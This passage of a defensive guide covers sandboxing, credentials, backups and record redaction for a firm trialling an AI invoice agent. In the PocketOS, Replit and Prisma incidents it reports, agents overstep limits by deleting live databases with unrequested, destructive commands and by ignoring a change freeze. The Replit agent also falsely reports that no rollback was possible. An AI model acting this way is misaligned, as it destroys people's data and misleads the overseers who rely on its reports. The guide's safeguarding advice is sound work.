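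Even a correct settings file may not apply everywhere. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* notes that if a firm distributes the file by hand, any machine that doesn't receive it is not restricted by it. GitHub (2026) called any program outside a firm's policy "a gap" in a July notice about extending these settings to more of its products. The Copilot app's sandbox is off by default, and it does not cover sessions that run in the cloud or on a remote machine. Changes to the sandbox's settings affect only new or restarted sessions, so an agent that is already running could keep its old permissions.

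How a product responds when it cannot apply a limit also matters. If the operating system cannot enforce the policy that the Copilot app requests, the command fails with an error. Convective warns that some other tools carry on without a sandbox. Documentation may not cover this behaviour. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) complains that sandboxing products are rarely documented thoroughly, though he praises Anthropic's account as an exception.

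The wholesaler can check this itself with a short acceptance test before it copies in any invoices. The IT manager creates a text file outside the workspace containing a harmless phrase that appears nowhere else, such as "marker 7731". The manager also picks a harmless public web address that the workspace should block, and puts a dummy invoice in the read-only folder.

| Attempt from inside the workspace | Result the firm wants |
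|---|---|
| Read the marker file | An error, and an entry in the log |
| Request the blocked address | A refusal, and an entry in the proxy's record |
| Change the dummy invoice | An error, and an unchanged file |
| Read the dummy invoice | Success |
| Save a note in the proposals folder | Success |

The last two attempts are included because a workspace in which nothing works would pass the others. If the allow list contains any addresses, the IT manager should also request one of them, to rule out a network outage.

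The IT manager should make each attempt both by asking the agent and by running the equivalent command in the workspace without the model. An agent may refuse to open the marker file because the request looks suspicious. That is good behaviour, but it doesn't test the sandbox, and the same agent might comply with a more persuasive request in an invoice. The direct command shows whether the limit works in the workspace. Tools such as web search may run outside the workspace and bypass its network limits, so the agent should also try the blocked address with every tool it has.

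The log entries need a separate check. Windows, for instance, does not normally record refused attempts to open a file until an administrator turns on auditing. If the agent cannot open the marker file and no log records the attempt, the limit works, but the firm would not know if the agent tried to open the payroll folder every night.

Convective recommends keeping the attempts in a script and repeating them after every change, because an update can stop a rule from working. For a small trial, the IT manager could run the script each Monday and after any update to the agent. If "marker 7731" appears in a reply, nobody has lost anything, but the trial should stop until the IT manager has found out how the agent reached the file.

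## Separating accounts, credentials and databases

File and network limits protect much less if the workspace contains a credential for a live system. Suppose the IT manager copies a folder of purchase orders into the wholesaler's workspace and overlooks a small settings file containing the password that an export program uses to log in to the accounting system. The accounting system accepts that password from any person or program, so if the agent can connect, it has all the export program's rights, even if it can only open files in its workspace. If the network limits block the connection, the agent could still copy the password into a proposal, where every clerk could read it.

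### The PocketOS incident

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms. It kept its live database on a volume, a storage disk rented from the cloud provider Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the volume with a single command. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an AI agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do. The deletion required a token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but the token also worked for every other function of Railway's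 programming interface (API), including deletion.

The deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the volume's backups, and the latest copy PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

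Sources disagree about the date of the deletion. In a post published on 25 April, Crane wrote that it had happened the previous afternoon, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

Early reports describe the data as lost because Crane wrote his post before Railway had recovered it. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both say the recovery took 30 minutes once Cooper was involved. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the wait at two days. The figures are compatible because PocketOS spent most of the two days waiting for an answer.

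Railway published its own statement the following Tuesday. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the command, the token stored on the user's machine and its access to the whole account, but Crane is the only source for the credential mismatch.

There is even less evidence about why the agent acted this way. When Crane asked, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats the reply as a confession. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* objects that a language model cannot report its own reasoning and only produces plausible text from its context, which included the rules. The objection is sound with regard to the agent's motive. A firm investigating an incident should rely on the logs and use the agent's explanation only to decide where to look.

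PocketOS would have kept its data if the agent had been unable to read that token. The agent was working in the company's staging environment, but the separation failed because the token gave it access to the live system.

### A separate identity

The agent should have its own accounts instead of using an employee's. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API accepted the deletion because the request carried a valid token, just as it would have accepted one from an ordinary script. Similarly, if the wholesaler's agent and clerk both used the clerk's login, the accounting system's log would name the clerk whichever of them had changed a supplier's bank details.

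If the agent has its own account, such as "invoice-agent", the log shows which changes the agent made. The IT manager can also disable that account in an emergency without locking a clerk out, and can give it only the rights it needs for this one task. A clerk who has worked there for ten years may still have rights from previous jobs, such as editing price lists.

A separate account offers little protection if the agent runs on a computer where somebody else is signed in. If a browser on that computer is logged in to the firm's email or bank, the agent can get into those accounts without a password. The agent therefore needs its own operating system account and a browser that isn't signed in to anything.

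Separate accounts can add to costs because many business applications charge per user. Somebody also has to be responsible for them. When an employee leaves, a manager usually remembers to close the login, but an agent's login can easily stay open for years after a trial. At the wholesaler, the IT manager should own the agent's accounts and keep a list of them.

### Limits on each credential

A firm can limit a credential by resource (which records or systems it opens), by operation (what the holder may do there) and by time. The first two work best together. Suppose the wholesaler's accounting system holds suppliers, orders, deliveries, invoices and payments, and a user can read, create, change or delete each kind of record, which makes 20 possible rights. An agent that matches invoices needs only three of them, to read orders, deliveries and invoices. A credential limited only by resource,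 to those three kinds of record, would give the agent 12 rights and let it delete every order, while one limited only by operation, to reading, would give it five rights and let it see the suppliers' bank details.

Crane complains that Railway's tokens had no such limits. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers four levels of access. An account token gives access to everything the customer has, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to one project, or to a single environment within it, such as staging. The fourth, OAuth, lets a user grant an outside application specific permissions. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab accepts that Railway is partly to blame, because its screen for creating tokens did not make clear which kind to choose.

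Both are partly right. The Daily WTF went through the steps of creating a Railway token and found that even the narrowest kind, which was limited to one environment, allowed any action there. A staging token could not have affected PocketOS's live volume. But PocketOS wanted to manage web domains for its live service, and a token for that environment could still have deleted the live database.

The wholesaler's IT manager should test each credential by trying something it should not allow, such as deleting a dummy order in the trial database, because a token's name and intended purpose do not reliably show what it permits. If the deletion works, the credential is too broad. Nobody should run this test on live records.

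An expiry date limits how long a forgotten or stolen credential stays useful. The agent at PocketOS found a long-lived token from an earlier job, which would probably have been useless by then if it had expired when the job ended. But expiry gives no protection while a credential is valid, and even a one-hour token leaves enough time for a deletion that takes nine seconds. Software that renews short-lived tokens automatically needs a longer-lasting credential to do so, and the firm has to keep that credential away from the agent.

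Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's connection service, which issues short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's disk and lets the user choose which projects it can reach. This is a clear improvement on storing a token in a file. His claim that the service's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong, because an agent could use a permitted tool on the wrong project. Railway also has a commercial interest in recommending its own product.

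### A search for stored secrets

Before the trial, the IT manager should search everything the agent's account can open for passwords, keys and tokens. The PocketOS case shows that searching only the task's own folder is not enough. Settings files, scripts and saved browser passwords are obvious places to look. The machine's command history often contains passwords, as do spreadsheets that staff keep for convenience. Emails saved with invoices may include logins for suppliers' websites.

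Scanning programs, some of them free, can do much of this work. They look for known formats, since many services start all their tokens with the same few characters, and for strings that seem random. A common measure of randomness is the average information per character,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by the i-th distinct character. A token of 32 characters with no repeats scores 5 bits. The password "Olives2026" scores 3.1, hardly more than the word "warehouse" at 2.9, so a scanner that relied on this measure would miss it or flag half the dictionary. The IT manager should therefore also search for words such as "password" and "login", and plant a fake key beforehand to check that the scanner finds it.

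If the search finds a working credential, the IT manager should cancel it and issue a new one to whoever needs it, because copies may survive in snapshots or the agent's logs even after the file is deleted. It is easier to start with an empty desktop and add only the files the task requires, though each day's new invoices still need scanning.

The agent will need some credentials of its own, but the software that uses them should never include them in the text the model receives. An instruction hidden in an invoice could then still make the agent misuse the access those credentials give, but it could not make the agent copy them into a message.

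### The Replit incident and separate databases

Replit is a service for building applications by describing them to an agent, a practice known as vibe coding. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an application for members. At the time, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and live use, according to heise's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*.

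Lemkin declared a freeze on all changes. The project's instruction file also required the agent to show every proposed change and get explicit permission before making it. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* mentions eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent continued to change code during the freeze. On the ninth day, after some queries returned no results, it ran a command that applies the application's table design to the database. This deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

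When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent wrongly replied that it had destroyed every version of the database and that no rollback was possible. Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback function that covered database changes (The Stack, 2025), and Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself. He told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer.

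The loss was smaller than many headlines suggested. Heise describes the application as a demo, although it held real data, and reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. The Stack calls "production" a rather grand term for a quickly built pet project, and notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The widely repeated explanation that the agent "panicked" came from the agent itself, and is no more trustworthy than the one PocketOS received.

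If the development and live databases had been separate, the same command would have affected only test data. In a post of 20 July, which NDTV (2025) reproduces, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", promised Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. The freeze, by contrast, was only a written instruction, and SaaStr says that Replit's design gave users no way to enforce it.

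According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database but cannot modify the live one. It reads live data through a read replica, an up-to-date copy that accepts no changes. However, when a user publishes a new version, Replit applies any changes in the development database's structure to the live one. If the agent removed a column during development, the live column and its contents can therefore be deleted too. Replit flags such changes and waits for the user's approval. The separation also does not cover databases from other companies, which an application may use.

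Copying an application can also undo the separation. Under Replit's older system, a copy kept the original's connection address, so both versions used the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases only in June 2026. The wholesaler could make this mistake by cloning its accounting software for a trial, since the clone may still connect to the live records. The IT manager can check by changing a dummy order in the clone and looking for the change in the live system. This test is safer if the clone's connection to the live server is already blocked.

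A second database also doesn't help if the agent still has the address and password of the first. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells a developer's Reddit post from July 2026. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database and allowed it to run commands. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases, to compare two versions of the database's structure. This comparison needs a "shadow" database, which Prisma empties first, and the agent gave Prisma the live database's address instead. Prisma reset all 22 tables, then rebuilt the database from outdated files that omitted two of them, so those two vanished completely.

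The website was a personal project, and the developer could restore most of its content. As with PocketOS, the simplest prevention would have been to withhold the live credential. An agent that needs live data should get a read-only account or a read replica. The wholesaler's agent doesn't need live data for its trial. The IT manager can load copies of the orders and delivery records into a small database on the hosted desktop, and give the agent only that database's address.

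### Backups and rehearsed restores

Backups should be outside the agent's reach for the same reason as the live data. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The Daily WTF doubts that Railway physically stored them on the same volume, and Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable. The difference matters little to a customer who needs the data urgently, because the token that could delete PocketOS's database could also put its backups out of use.

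Railway rescued PocketOS, whose founder's post drew millions of views, but a firm cannot count on being rescued. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer asked Railway's support forum for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

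Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API. The change would have saved PocketOS's data, since Crane noticed the loss within minutes. It would be less useful to a firm that closes for the weekend, because a deletion requested on Friday afternoon would take effect on Sunday afternoon.

A backup with the same provider is also exposed to that provider's failures. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a fund worth $124 billion that would have lost everything it stored with Google Cloud if it had not kept a backup with another company. Google's copies in other regions did not prevent the loss. In May 2026 Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took its service offline. Railway's customers also depended on Google Cloud, which many of them had probably never considered.

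The wholesaler should copy its accounting database every night to storage with a different provider, under a separate login. The backup program should be able to add copies but not delete or overwrite them. This is worth doing even though the agent has no access to the accounting system, because the IT manager may have missed a password somewhere. The firm should keep the copies for several weeks, because a change to a supplier's account number may go unnoticed for days.

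The wholesaler would lose at most about 70 invoices with a nightly backup, but 4,500 with one that was three months old. PocketOS probably didn't know that it would have to rely on a three-month-old backup. The Daily WTF infers from that old copy that the company had once made backups outside Railway and then stopped.

A rehearsed restore would have revealed this. For the wholesaler, a rehearsal means loading last night's copy onto an empty machine and comparing the number of invoices and the total owed to suppliers with figures the firm recorded when it made the copy. A clerk should then open a few orders to check that they are complete. The IT manager should time the rehearsal so that the finance manager knows whether the firm would be without its accounts for two hours or two days. Staff also learn from a rehearsal which recovery functions exist, whereas Lemkin had to ask the agent that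 had deleted his data and got a wrong answer.

### The wholesaler's accounts

Suppose the trial runs from Monday 2 November to Friday 27 November 2026. The agent uses three credentials, and people or programs outside the workspace hold two more.

| Credential | Held by | Rights | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login to the hosted desktop | Agent | Read the invoices and records folders; write to the proposals folder; no administrator rights | 27 November |
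| Login to the trial database | Software around the model | Read copied orders and deliveries | 27 November |
| Key for the model vendor's service | Software around the model | Send requests, up to a spending limit | 27 November |
| Export login to the accounting system | IT manager, on a separate computer | Read orders, deliveries and invoices | 27 November |
| Backup login | Backup program, on a separate server | Read the accounting database; add copies to outside storage, without deleting any | None; review every three months |

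The agent has no account for the live accounting system, email or the bank. If a criminal obtained all three of its credentials, the worst results would be a leak of the copied records, false proposals and a bill from the model's vendor up to the spending limit. The leak would be the most serious, and the harm would depend on what the copies contain.

Some services do not let customers set an expiry date, so the IT manager should put the date in a calendar and delete those credentials by hand. On Monday 30 November, the IT manager should try all four expired credentials and confirm that each one fails. If the firm extends the trial, it should set a new expiry date for each credential only after checking that the agent still needs it.

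## Copying and redacting real records

A copy protects the original records from damage, but it discloses just as much if it leaks. The wholesaler loses nothing if the agent deletes every order in the trial database, because the accounting system still holds the originals. But if the agent sends those orders to a stranger, the stranger learns as much as from the originals.

Redaction, which means removing or masking sensitive details in real records, reduces what the records disclose but doesn't protect them from damage. An agent working on the firm's only copy of an invoice can still delete it, even if the bank details have been removed. The wholesaler therefore needs both copying and redaction. The IT manager should copy the records, redact the copies on a separate computer, and only then put them in the workspace. If the IT manager redacted them inside the workspace, the agent could read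 any file that had not been redacted yet.

### Snapshots, branches and subsets

The simplest copy is a full snapshot of the database, which keeps every link between records. At the wholesaler, it would also include every supplier's bank details and every payment the firm has made, but the agent needs only the records linked to 300 invoices.

Some database services offer branches. A branch shares the original's stored data, and the service saves separate data only for records that later change. The IT manager could create a branch in seconds, let the agent alter it, and then delete it. But a new branch contains everything in the original, so a leak from it would be just as serious. Redacting the branch may not solve this, because some services keep earlier states so that users can undo mistakes, and those states would still contain the unredacted records.

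A subset contains only the records the task needs, so it is the best choice for most trials. But business records refer to one another. An invoice contains an order number, the order contains a supplier number, and each delivery record contains an order number. If the IT manager copied 300 records at random from each list, most of the invoices would refer to orders missing from the copy.

Instead, the IT manager should start with the 300 invoices and follow the links. Each invoice leads to an order, and the order leads to a supplier and some products. An order doesn't list its deliveries, so the IT manager has to search the delivery records for the order number. The copy must also include earlier invoices for the same order, so that the agent can notice if a supplier has billed twice. The search also needs a stopping rule. A supplier leads to all its other orders, and those lead to products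 that other suppliers also sell, so a script that followed every link could copy most of the database.

The subset should include some orders that match none of the 300 invoices. Otherwise, the agent could use elimination to match an invoice that has no order number, which a clerk can't do. Adding each supplier's other open orders makes the trial more realistic. Finally, the IT manager can check that the number of these 300 invoices with no order is the same in the copy as in the accounting system. The number need not be zero, since some invoices arrive without a valid order number.

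### Masking and consistent stand-ins

The most reliable way to redact a field is to leave it out. Matching an invoice to an order doesn't require bank details, so the IT manager can omit them from the trial database. In the invoices themselves, which are continuous text, a script can mask each account number with a fixed marker such as XXXX.

Masking works badly for supplier names. If every supplier becomes "REDACTED", the agent can't use the name to find the order when an invoice lacks an order number. Inconsistent masking is worse because it creates false matches. Suppose Bellini Foods sends an invoice for olive oil, and the redaction tool numbers the companies separately in each file. Bellini might be "Company 1" on its invoice and "Company 3" in the order records, where "Company 1" is a cheese supplier. The agent would look for olive oil among the cheese supplier's orders and report that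 no order existed. The clerks would count this as the agent's mistake, although the redaction caused it.

Pseudonymisation avoids this by giving each supplier the same stand-in everywhere, which only somebody with separately held information can link back to the name. One way to create the stand-ins is a keyed hash. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and there is no practical way to calculate the text from the string. A keyed hash also mixes in a secret key. For the wholesaler, it would work as follows:

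1. The IT manager generates a long random key and stores it outside the workspace.
2. A script puts each supplier's name into a standard form, so that "Bellini Foods Ltd" and "BELLINI FOODS" both become "bellini foods".
3. The script feeds the key and the standard name into a keyed hash function such as HMAC-SHA256, which returns a string of 64 characters.
4. It keeps the first eight characters and replaces the name with, say, "Supplier 3f9a61c2" in every invoice, order and delivery record.

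Without the key, anyone with a list of food suppliers could hash each name and look for the results in the leaked records. Numbers are even easier to guess. British bank account numbers normally have eight digits, so an ordinary computer could try all 100 million within minutes.

The number of characters matters because two suppliers with the same stand-in would look like one company. Each character has 16 possible values, so four characters allow 65,536 stand-ins. With 400 suppliers there are 79,800 possible pairs, and the chance that at least one pair shares a stand-in is about 70 per cent. With eight characters, the chance falls to about 1 in 54,000.

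Converting names to a standard form is the step most likely to fail. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that ignores capital letters, so it gives "ANDRE KOWALCZYK" and "Andre Kowalczyk" the same placeholder. But it gives "Andre" alone a different one, as if he were another person. The wholesaler would have the same problem with an invoice headed "Bellini". It can reduce the problem by listing the known spellings of each supplier's name and hashing the supplier's number in the accounting system instead of the name.

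This tidying also makes the trial easier than real work, because recognising that "Bellini" and "Bellini Foods Ltd" are the same company is part of matching invoices. The clerks should note which invoices the script corrected, so that the firm doesn't credit the agent with that work.

The wholesaler can also hash account numbers if it later wants the agent to flag changes to suppliers' bank details. The agent could then detect that an account number had changed without seeing the number itself. But a single mistyped digit produces a completely different hash, so the agent could not tell a typing error from a new account.

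### How ordinary details identify people

Removing names is often not enough, because a combination of ordinary details can identify one person. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that zip code, date of birth and gender together uniquely identify 87 per cent of Americans. A rough calculation shows why the figure is so high. Eighty years of birth dates and two genders give about 58,400 combinations. If a zip code has 10,000 residents spread evenly across them, the chance nobody else shares a given resident's combination is about e^(−10,000/58,400), or 84 per cent.

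Generalisation reduces this risk by replacing exact values with broader ones, such as a region for a postcode. The usual measure is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same combination of identifying details as at least k − 1 others. To find k, the IT manager groups records with identical identifying details and counts the records in the smallest group. Somebody who knows those details about a person then has at most a 1/k chance of picking the right record. Krčo and colleagues note that the UK's standard for health data uses a k of 5, which limits the chance to 20 per cent.

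Suppose one of the wholesaler's suppliers is a farmer who trades under his own name and is the only maker of goat's cheese in his postcode district. Replacing his name with a code doesn't hide him if the table still lists his product and district. If the table describes him only as a dairy supplier in the South West, and four other sole traders fit that description, he is in a group of five.

Even then, if all five have a disputed invoice, a reader who knows the farmer learns that he has one too. The measure also works poorly for invoices, because the agent needs exact quantities, prices and dates to match them, and hardly any two invoices share all three. Almost every invoice is therefore in a group of one, and anybody with the supplier's copy could recognise it. The wholesaler can generalise addresses, but it can't make the invoices anonymous and still use them for this task.

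### How much automatic redaction misses

Software that redacts free text first has to find the identifiers, and its recall is the share it finds. Presidio, a free toolkit from Microsoft, uses fixed patterns to find structured items such as email addresses and card numbers, and a language-processing model to find names. It gives each detection a score, and the user chooses the minimum score that counts. *Hardening x402* (2026) points out that these scores are not probabilities, so a minimum of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine detections in ten are correct.

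Yashwant and colleagues tested four redaction designs on 100 invented résumés containing 900 identifiers. The simplest used patterns and a search for the applicant's name, and it found 88.9 per cent. It missed the names of all 100 referees, because it had not been given them to search for and names follow no fixed pattern. Presidio and two designs that combined patterns with name detection found all 900 identifiers. The résumés all had the same layout and used only five referees' names, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how well these designs would handle messier documents. Speed is no reason to skip redaction, since the fastest design that found every identifier took 13 milliseconds per résumé.

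OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a detection model that can run on a laptop, so a firm can redact its records before sending anything to an outside service. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi et al., 2026) reports a recall of 98 per cent on a large synthetic benchmark. In a separate test, the model found 92 per cent of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before them, but 32 per cent when there was no such phrase. Recall for account numbers fell from 100 to 80 per cent. This is a particular concern for invoices, because extracting the text from the page may leave the heading "Account no." several lines from the number.

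The model can also miss uncommon names, initials, industry-specific identifiers, and passwords in unfamiliar formats. Its developers recommend human review for financial work and say the model is not "an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee".

An outside test found much lower figures for financial text. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, found that the model's recall was 85 per cent on general synthetic text but 49 per cent on English financial documents. Uppala counted an identifier as found only if the model marked its exact beginning and end, whereas OpenAI's 98 per cent figure includes credit for partial matches. The stricter rule explains some of the gap between the two studies, but not the fall from 85 to 49 per cent, because Uppala applied it to both kinds of text. On the financial documents, the model did fairly well on names but poorly on account numbers and dates.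 Presidio scored lower overall than Privacy Filter on these documents.

Recall also depends on what the testers count as an identifier. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, point out that datasets differ in how they treat business phone numbers and card numbers showing only the last four digits. When they relabelled one popular benchmark under their own definitions, they rejected most of the original labels in five categories, including passport numbers and tax numbers. One rejected label marked a passport number in a sentence that didn't mention a passport. Before comparing products, the wholesaler should write down what it wants to remove, such as the mobile numbers of suppliers' sales staff.

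People miss identifiers too. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked 85 participants to redact excerpts from a set of 200 varied documents. On average, participants redacted 89.4 per cent of the items that the researchers considered sensitive in any context. They redacted only 47.7 per cent of the items whose sensitivity depended on the situation, partly because some participants redacted nearly all of them and others hardly any. On the same excerpts, the best language models scored slightly higher than the participants' pooled decisions, on a scale that also penalises unnecessary redaction. A clerk who checks the software's work is therefore useful but will not catch everything.

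Redaction software can mistake the wholesaler's order numbers and quantities for personal identifiers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined maths tutoring transcripts that a data provider had redacted with Presidio. Presidio had missed 159 names, and more than 90 per cent of the items it had marked as phone numbers or driving licence numbers were neither. If it wrongly redacted order number 4471 on an invoice, the agent would lose its best evidence for matching the invoice to its order. The IT manager should compare the order numbers, quantities and prices before and after redaction.

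### Identification after redaction

Recall gives every identifier equal weight, even though a missed phone number can identify a person and a missed gender rarely does. Krčo and colleagues therefore measured how often a language model could still identify the person in a redacted text. They generated transcripts of medical appointments, meetings and chatbot conversations about invented people with realistic combinations of details, and ran 12 redaction tools on the transcripts. The same model then guessed the missing details. They counted a person as identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or enough other details to narrow the US population to fewer than five people.

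Averaged across the tools, the attack succeeded for 44 per cent of texts with identifiers in standard form and 69 per cent of those with identifiers in unusual forms, such as odd formatting or partial masking. The rates for the best tool on both measures were 22 and 33 per cent, but it also often removed harmless text. For identifiers in standard form, most of the remaining risk came from combinations of ordinary details.

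These rates probably overstate the risk for a typical invoice. Krčo and colleagues chose people because their details made them easy to single out, and an invoice contains fewer personal details than a medical appointment. But their attacker was GPT-4.1, which newer models have overtaken, and it had no web access. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an agent full internet access and found that it could identify pseudonymous users of the discussion site Hacker News with high precision.

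An invoice can also reveal a business secret without naming anybody. A price of £18.50 a case would interest a competitor who could guess the supplier from the product. *RedacBench* (2026) tests for this kind of disclosure, using 514 texts and 187 security policies to check whether a reader can still infer personal or organisational secrets after redaction. The task requires prices, so the wholesaler should multiply all those on the invoices and orders by the same secret factor. With a factor of 1.37, £18.50 becomes about £25.35 in both places. The invoices will still match the orders as long as the script rounds the unit prices first and recalculates the totals from them. Anybody who knows one real price could work out the factor, so this protects only against a casual reader.

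### What 98 per cent recall means for 1,500 invoices

Suppose each invoice contains 20 identifiers, including names, phone numbers, email addresses and account numbers. If a redaction tool has a recall of 98 per cent and finds each identifier independently of the others, the chance that it finds all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so about a third of the invoices keep at least one identifier.

| Recall | Invoices with a missed identifier, out of 1,500 | Out of the 300 in the trial |
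|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,318 | 264 |
| 98% | 499 | 100 |
| 99% | 273 | 55 |
| 99.9% | 30 | 6 |
| 99.99% | 3 | Fewer than 1 |

In practice, misses are not independent, because a tool confused by one supplier's layout will probably miss the same details on every invoice from that supplier. At the same recall, the misses would then affect fewer invoices, but the people at that supplier would have almost no protection. The IT manager should therefore check at least one redacted invoice from every supplier, as well as a random sample.

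Redacted records can still contain identifiers even if a check of a sample finds none. Suppose a clerk checks 50 redacted invoices that originally contained 1,000 identifiers in total, and finds that none were missed. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, about 17 of the 300 invoices would still contain an identifier. This estimate assumes that the clerk overlooked nothing.

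The wholesaler can do better because it already knows most of what it wants to remove. The accounting system lists suppliers' names, contacts, addresses and bank details, so a script can search each invoice for those exact values, with and without spaces. Yashwant and colleagues use the same approach for the applicant's name. The wholesaler can then use a detection tool to look for anything not on the list, such as the name of a new salesperson. Each day's invoices need to be processed the same way, with the same key, before they enter the workspace.

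### Hidden content in files

A redacted page can still contain the original text. If somebody draws a black rectangle over an account number in a PDF, the number often stays in the file underneath, where software that extracts text for the agent can read it. Scanned invoices often have a hidden layer of text too, which the scanner adds to make the document searchable.

Office documents can contain comments, tracked changes, hidden columns and the author's name. A clerk's comment that a supplier's salesman "always tries it on" would be personal data about the salesman and probably about the clerk too. PDFs can have other files attached, and an email saved with an invoice includes its headers and often a long chain of earlier messages. A file name such as "invoice_J_Kowalczyk.pdf" can also identify somebody.

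Creating new files is safer than cleaning the old ones. The IT manager can extract the visible text of each invoice, redact it, and save it as plain text under a new name. This removes comments, attachments and properties. Some extraction tools include hidden text, so the IT manager should put a made-up name in the comments and hidden text of a test invoice and search the output for it. Plain text loses the page layout, which sometimes helps a model read a table. If the layout matters, the IT manager can turn the page into an image, cover the sensitive areas, and save only the covered image.

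The conversion may also remove instructions that an attacker has hidden in an invoice. This makes the workspace safer but the trial less realistic. If the redaction script removes all such instructions, the wholesaler cannot conclude from the trial that the agent resists prompt injection.

### Data-protection duties

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a copy of personal data is still personal data, even if the firm made it only for a test. The wholesaler's invoices may name suppliers' employees and the warehouse workers who signed for deliveries. A sole trader's bank details are also personal data. A contract may make a limited company's prices confidential, though they are not normally personal data. A British firm would follow the UK's version of the GDPR, which has the same basic principles.

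*IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), by France's data protection authority (CNIL) and the country's advisory council on AI (CIANum), stresses that the GDPR applies to agents in full. An organisation may use only the personal data a task requires, for defined purposes, and may keep it only for a limited time. The paper also recommends sandboxing to limit what a leak could expose. Copying a small, redacted subset of records into a sandbox fits this advice well. The legal blog Inside Global Tech describes the document as exploratory, so it is a guide to the regulator's thinking and not a set of new rules.

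Spain's regulator published guidance in February 2026. Iglesias explains in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that the regulator expects the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) to design and document the data flows. The wholesaler could list on one page which records go to the hosted desktop, which text goes to the model's vendor, and who can read each copy.

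Whether pseudonymised data counts as personal data can depend on who holds it. The main recent ruling is *EDPS v SRB* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. After a Spanish bank failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, and several people complained that nobody had told them their comments would be shared. The court held that pseudonymised data need not be treated as personal data "in all cases and for every person". It may not be personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way of identifying the people.

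The court also held that the SRB should have told people who would receive their data, whether or not it was personal data for Deloitte, because the duty to inform arises when an organisation collects the data, and the SRB could identify the commenters. The court sent the rest of the dispute back to the lower court. The ruling concerned the data-protection law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines the key terms identically. UK courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

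The wholesaler holds the key that links its stand-ins to the real details, so the redacted invoices in its possession are still personal data. It needs a lawful basis for the trial, and its privacy notice should cover the model's vendor as a recipient. The vendor might be able to argue that it can't identify anybody, but not for any invoice where the software missed a name. The wholesaler should assume that the software will miss some names, and should therefore sign a data-processing agreement with the vendor.

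In the UK, organisations can test whether data is anonymous by asking whether a "motivated intruder", a determined person without special access, could identify somebody from it. According to Krčo and colleagues, recent guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office requires organisations to consider how language models could help such a person.

### The provider's copies and deletion

The text an agent reads becomes part of its prompt, and Yashwant and colleagues point out that each prompt ends up in the model provider's systems, in the application's logs, and often in a separate monitoring tool that stores prompts and responses for debugging. Redacting the text before the software sends it protects all these copies, whereas redacting only the logs would leave the provider with the full text.

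Before the trial, the IT manager should find out how long the vendor keeps prompts and responses, whether its employees can read them, and whether it uses them to train models. Some vendors keep certain material longer than their standard period, for instance to investigate abuse, and business accounts may have different terms from personal ones. The answers should be in the contract, because a vendor can change a help page at any time. If the vendor won't commit to a deletion date, the firm should assume anything it sends could remain there indefinitely.

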